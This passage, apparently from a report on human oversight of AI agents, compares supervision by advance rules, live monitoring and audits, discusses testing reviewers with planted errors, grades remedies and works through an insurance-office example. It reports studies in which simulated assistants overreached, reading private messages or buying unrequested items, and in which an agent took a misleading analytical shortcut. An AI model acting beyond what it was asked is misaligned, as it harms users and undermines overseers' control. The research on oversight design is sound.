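Demir and the maintainer could inspect the code itself, so they did not depend on the agent's description of it. The maintainer could refuse the change, and could take as long as necessary because nothing would enter the project without approval. But the outcome also involved luck, because Demir came across the change while looking for projects to improve his CV, and nobody had assigned him to check it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

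### Where to place people

Reviewers' time does the most good on actions that could cause serious harm and that nobody could undo. Other actions may need a different kind of supervision:

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | The system acts, and people check a random sample later. Example: a $30 underpayment | The system waits briefly so that a person can cancel. Example: a clumsy email to a customer |
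| Serious harm | The system acts, with an alarm and someone ready to reverse it. Example: a suspended welfare benefit | A person approves it first, with the full file and enough time, or the organisation forbids it. Example: deleting a hospital's only copy of its records |

Whether someone can undo an action often depends on how soon they notice it. An agency can restore a wrongly suspended benefit the next day with little harm done, but after two months the family may have lost its home. An action may also look reversible only because nobody has tried to reverse it. For example, an office that has never restored its records from a backup doesn't know whether it can. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that permission systems should show more clearly whether an action can be undone, since the person answering a request may have to guess.

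Organisations can make some actions reversible by delaying them. The finance clerk's evening list did this in the imaginary insurance office. The office could restore part of that protection by holding payments to newly added bank accounts for a day and notifying the customer. Most customers would lose little by waiting, and the customer, who is the person most likely to recognise a fraud, would have time to object.

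A delay doesn't help when waiting causes the harm, as when a power grid is about to fail. Such cases need the automatic response that Bainbridge recommended, and people should spend their time testing it and deciding when it triggers.

### Rules, live monitoring and later audits

People can supervise an agent by setting rules before it starts, watching while it works or auditing what it has done. Setting rules in advance means nobody has to make the decision while tired or in a hurry. But in the experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action.

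The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same simulated day of a personal assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. For another, an AI model allowed eight actions that the task required and referred the other ten to the person. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

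| Group | People | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| AI model decides the clear cases | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| Writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

Yan recruited more than half of the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original random sample, the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved actions one by one. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 40 points, partly because this sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

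The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. The group that had to decide on every action individually approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to the rules group, because people who had chosen "never" received no request to refuse. But the blocking rates in the table include those automatic refusals, and the rules group still has the lowest rate.

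"Never" would have been a good rule for private information, since the task required no actions of that kind, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. It was riskier for other kinds of action, where "never" rules also blocked 11 actions across the group that the task required. People might do better with narrower rules, such as "never send money to someone new", though Yan did not test this.

The experiment used an imaginary day with little at stake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help. The experiment also lasted only about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about people who have answered requests all afternoon. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in protection.

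Rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. In a separate test with simulated rules, Yan's AI classifier let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

Detailed instructions are another way to supervise in advance, but they can take nearly as much work as the task. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can analyse data acceptably. Its scientists argued over how much to tell an agent. It had to guess the method if the prompt was short, but writing a long prompt meant doing much of the thinking themselves. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run.

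Live monitoring lets a person step in before the work is finished, provided the mistake is visible. One of the laboratory's tasks was to label whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. A scientist there checked the labels by graphing the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so lines that rise and fall together indicate an error. But the programming language Python numbers video frames from 0, while MATLAB starts from 1. An agent that overlooks this difference attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the graph still looks fine. The scientists checked the agents' work after each run, so this is evidence of what a visual check can miss, not of how well people monitor under time pressure.

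Auditors can work more slowly and examine the whole process, but the record may be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to find the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. Their log was 7,230 words long, which takes 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

An auditor who saves time by checking only the answer can miss a bad method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The result fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to be close to the average. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method.

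Rules set in advance suit actions that should never happen, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because nobody has to reconsider those actions case by case. Live monitoring suits harm that builds up slowly and visibly. Audits are best at finding repeated mistakes that the organisation can still correct.

### How to tell whether reviewers are working

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. Planted threats also make targets less rare, which counters people's tendency to miss things they seldom find.

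The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If an adjuster catches 10 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. With 100 out of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. The office also has to remove the planted errors that the adjuster misses before they lead to wrong payments.

Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, staff may recognise old examples or warn each other that a test is under way, and the office can plant only errors that someone has thought of. The office should also count how many sound decisions each reviewer blocks.

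Override rates, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change, are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a fall can come from a better system or from less careful reviewers. Comparing reviewers helps to separate the two. If the office distributes claims at random, and over several months one adjuster changes 6% of decisions while another changes 0.5%, differences between their claims probably don't explain the gap. An experienced colleague can re-examine a sample from each to find out which adjuster is right. But if managers set a target override rate of 3%, adjusters can meet it by changing details that don't matter.

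Review time is most informative when the office compares it with the difficulty of the claim. An adjuster who spends 30 seconds on both a broken window and a house fire is probably not reviewing the fire claim carefully. Very short times are strong evidence that nobody read the file, as with the 1.2 seconds at Cigna. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because an adjuster can leave a claim open without reading it. The office should also judge difficulty independently of the AI system, for instance by the number of documents. Otherwise, claims that the system gets wrong with high confidence will count as easy.

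*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to manipulate the numbers. The paper suggests responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers would then have less reason to hide their mistakes, though someone who keeps missing serious errors should eventually do different work.

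### Remedies and the evidence for them

The same paper lists more than 20 ways to support reviewers. It makes a useful checklist, but much of it comes from research on other kinds of automation, and its authors added a few ideas of their own. A place on the list is not evidence that a remedy works for AI agents. The grades below cover several of its proposals, along with shutdown drills and automatic stops:

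| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Where the best evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Moderate | An experiment with AI advice |
| Fewer and larger decisions | Weak | Users' preferences and behaviour |
| Breaks and rotation | Strong for breaks on long watches, weak for AI review | Laboratory tests of attention |
| Practice without the system | Moderate for attention, weak for lasting skill | A flight simulator |
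| Reviewers who don't gain from approval | Moderate | Pollution audits |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Weak | Accidents and outages |
| Automatic stops | Strong for harms they can measure, mixed for side effects | Financial markets |

An adjuster who writes down an amount before seeing the system's proposal has something to compare it with. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people used an AI system to help them pick healthier ingredients for meals. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when it simply showed them the suggestion with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that lets reviewers choose the design may lose the benefit. Deciding first also requires reviewers to assess each case in full, so it is practical only for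 a limited number of important decisions.

Grouping many small approvals into fewer, larger decisions should leave people more time for each. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, and Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of once at the end. Neither finding shows that people catch more dangerous actions. In Yan's experiment, people given ten requests blocked no more overreach than people given 18, although the session was probably too short for fatigue to matter. People reviewing a large decision can also miss one harmful step among 30 sensible ones.

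There is better evidence for breaks, because a half-hour rest completely restored performance in Mackworth's clock experiment. Moving people between tasks may help for the same reason. It is less clear that either would prevent the decline in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, since fatigue may not have been the only cause.

Doing an automated task by hand for a while can improve people's attention even if they haven't lost any skill. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a long run and caught more of the automation's failures after handing it back. It is uncertain how much regular practice preserves skill over years of AI use, and the colonoscopy studies did not test practice sessions as a remedy.

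A developer who wants to finish a task gains from approving the agent's next action, so the developer is not an impartial reviewer. The best evidence for having someone else do the review comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment also made other changes, such as paying auditors for accuracy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

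Evidence for rehearsing a shutdown comes mainly from organisations that had no plan, such as Knight Capital and, for part of its recovery, AWS. Neither case proves that a rehearsal would have worked. But however a drill goes, it shows how many cases staff can handle by hand and who can stop the system. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat its work, and treating these duties as part of the job rather than extra work.

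An automatic stop can work even when nobody is watching. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the program that sent the orders, the limit could have cut the losses to a small fraction of what they were.

Automatic stops can also have side effects. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% during most of the trading day. When China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, it halted trading on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended it. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. A limit works only for harm that software can measure. Setting a maximum payment is easy, but writing a rule that stops an insurer from refusing a valid claim is much harder.

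### How fewer reviews can stop more serious errors

The imaginary insurance office can use several of these remedies together. It still has six reviewers working seven hours a day and receives 1,200 claims a day. All figures below are invented.

At present, the reviewers spend two minutes on every claim. The system makes six serious errors a day, such as paying a large sum to the wrong person or refusing a family that has nowhere to live. Reviewers recognise 30% of these errors and stop only 80% of those, because some payments go out before anyone objects.

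The office then selects 180 claims a day for full review, using fixed criteria: large amounts, refusals and newly added bank accounts. These claims contain 90% of the serious errors. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each and write down their own decision before seeing the system's. No payment or refusal in this group takes effect until a reviewer approves it. Reviewers also examine 30 randomly chosen claims from the other 1,020.

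| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed per day | 1,200 | 210 |
| Minutes per claim | 2 | 10 |
| Share of reviewers' time in use | 95% | 83% |
| Coverage of serious errors | 100% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 60% |
| Intervention rate | 80% | 95% |
| Share of serious errors stopped | 24% | 51% |

The last row is the product of coverage, detection and intervention. Of the 600 serious errors the system makes over 100 days, reviewers stopped 144 before the change and stop about 308 after it, although they now review less than a fifth as many claims. They also have more spare time for sudden bursts of work.

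More small errors get through. If the system makes 1,800 of them in 100 days, spread evenly across all claims, reviewers now stop about 180, down from about 430. The office can correct many of the rest later if the random sample reveals a pattern. It should also stop telling customers that a person reviews every claim.

Most of the gain comes from the higher detection rate. If reviewers still recognised only 30% of the serious errors they saw, despite the extra time and the new procedure, the new arrangement would stop about 26% of all serious errors, hardly better than before. The office should measure the new detection rate before it relies on the redesign. By planting two errors a day for 100 days, it could estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points.

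The selection criteria matter too. With the new detection and intervention rates, the redesign beats the old arrangement only if the reviewed claims contain more than 42% of the serious errors. The office can check this with the random sample, which over 100 days covers 3,000 of the 102,000 claims that would otherwise go unreviewed. If the criteria work as planned, those 102,000 claims contain 60 serious errors, and reviewers should find about one in the sample, compared with about five if the criteria miss half of all serious errors. These small numbers vary by chance, but an office that finds five should look at what those claims have in common and widen its criteria.
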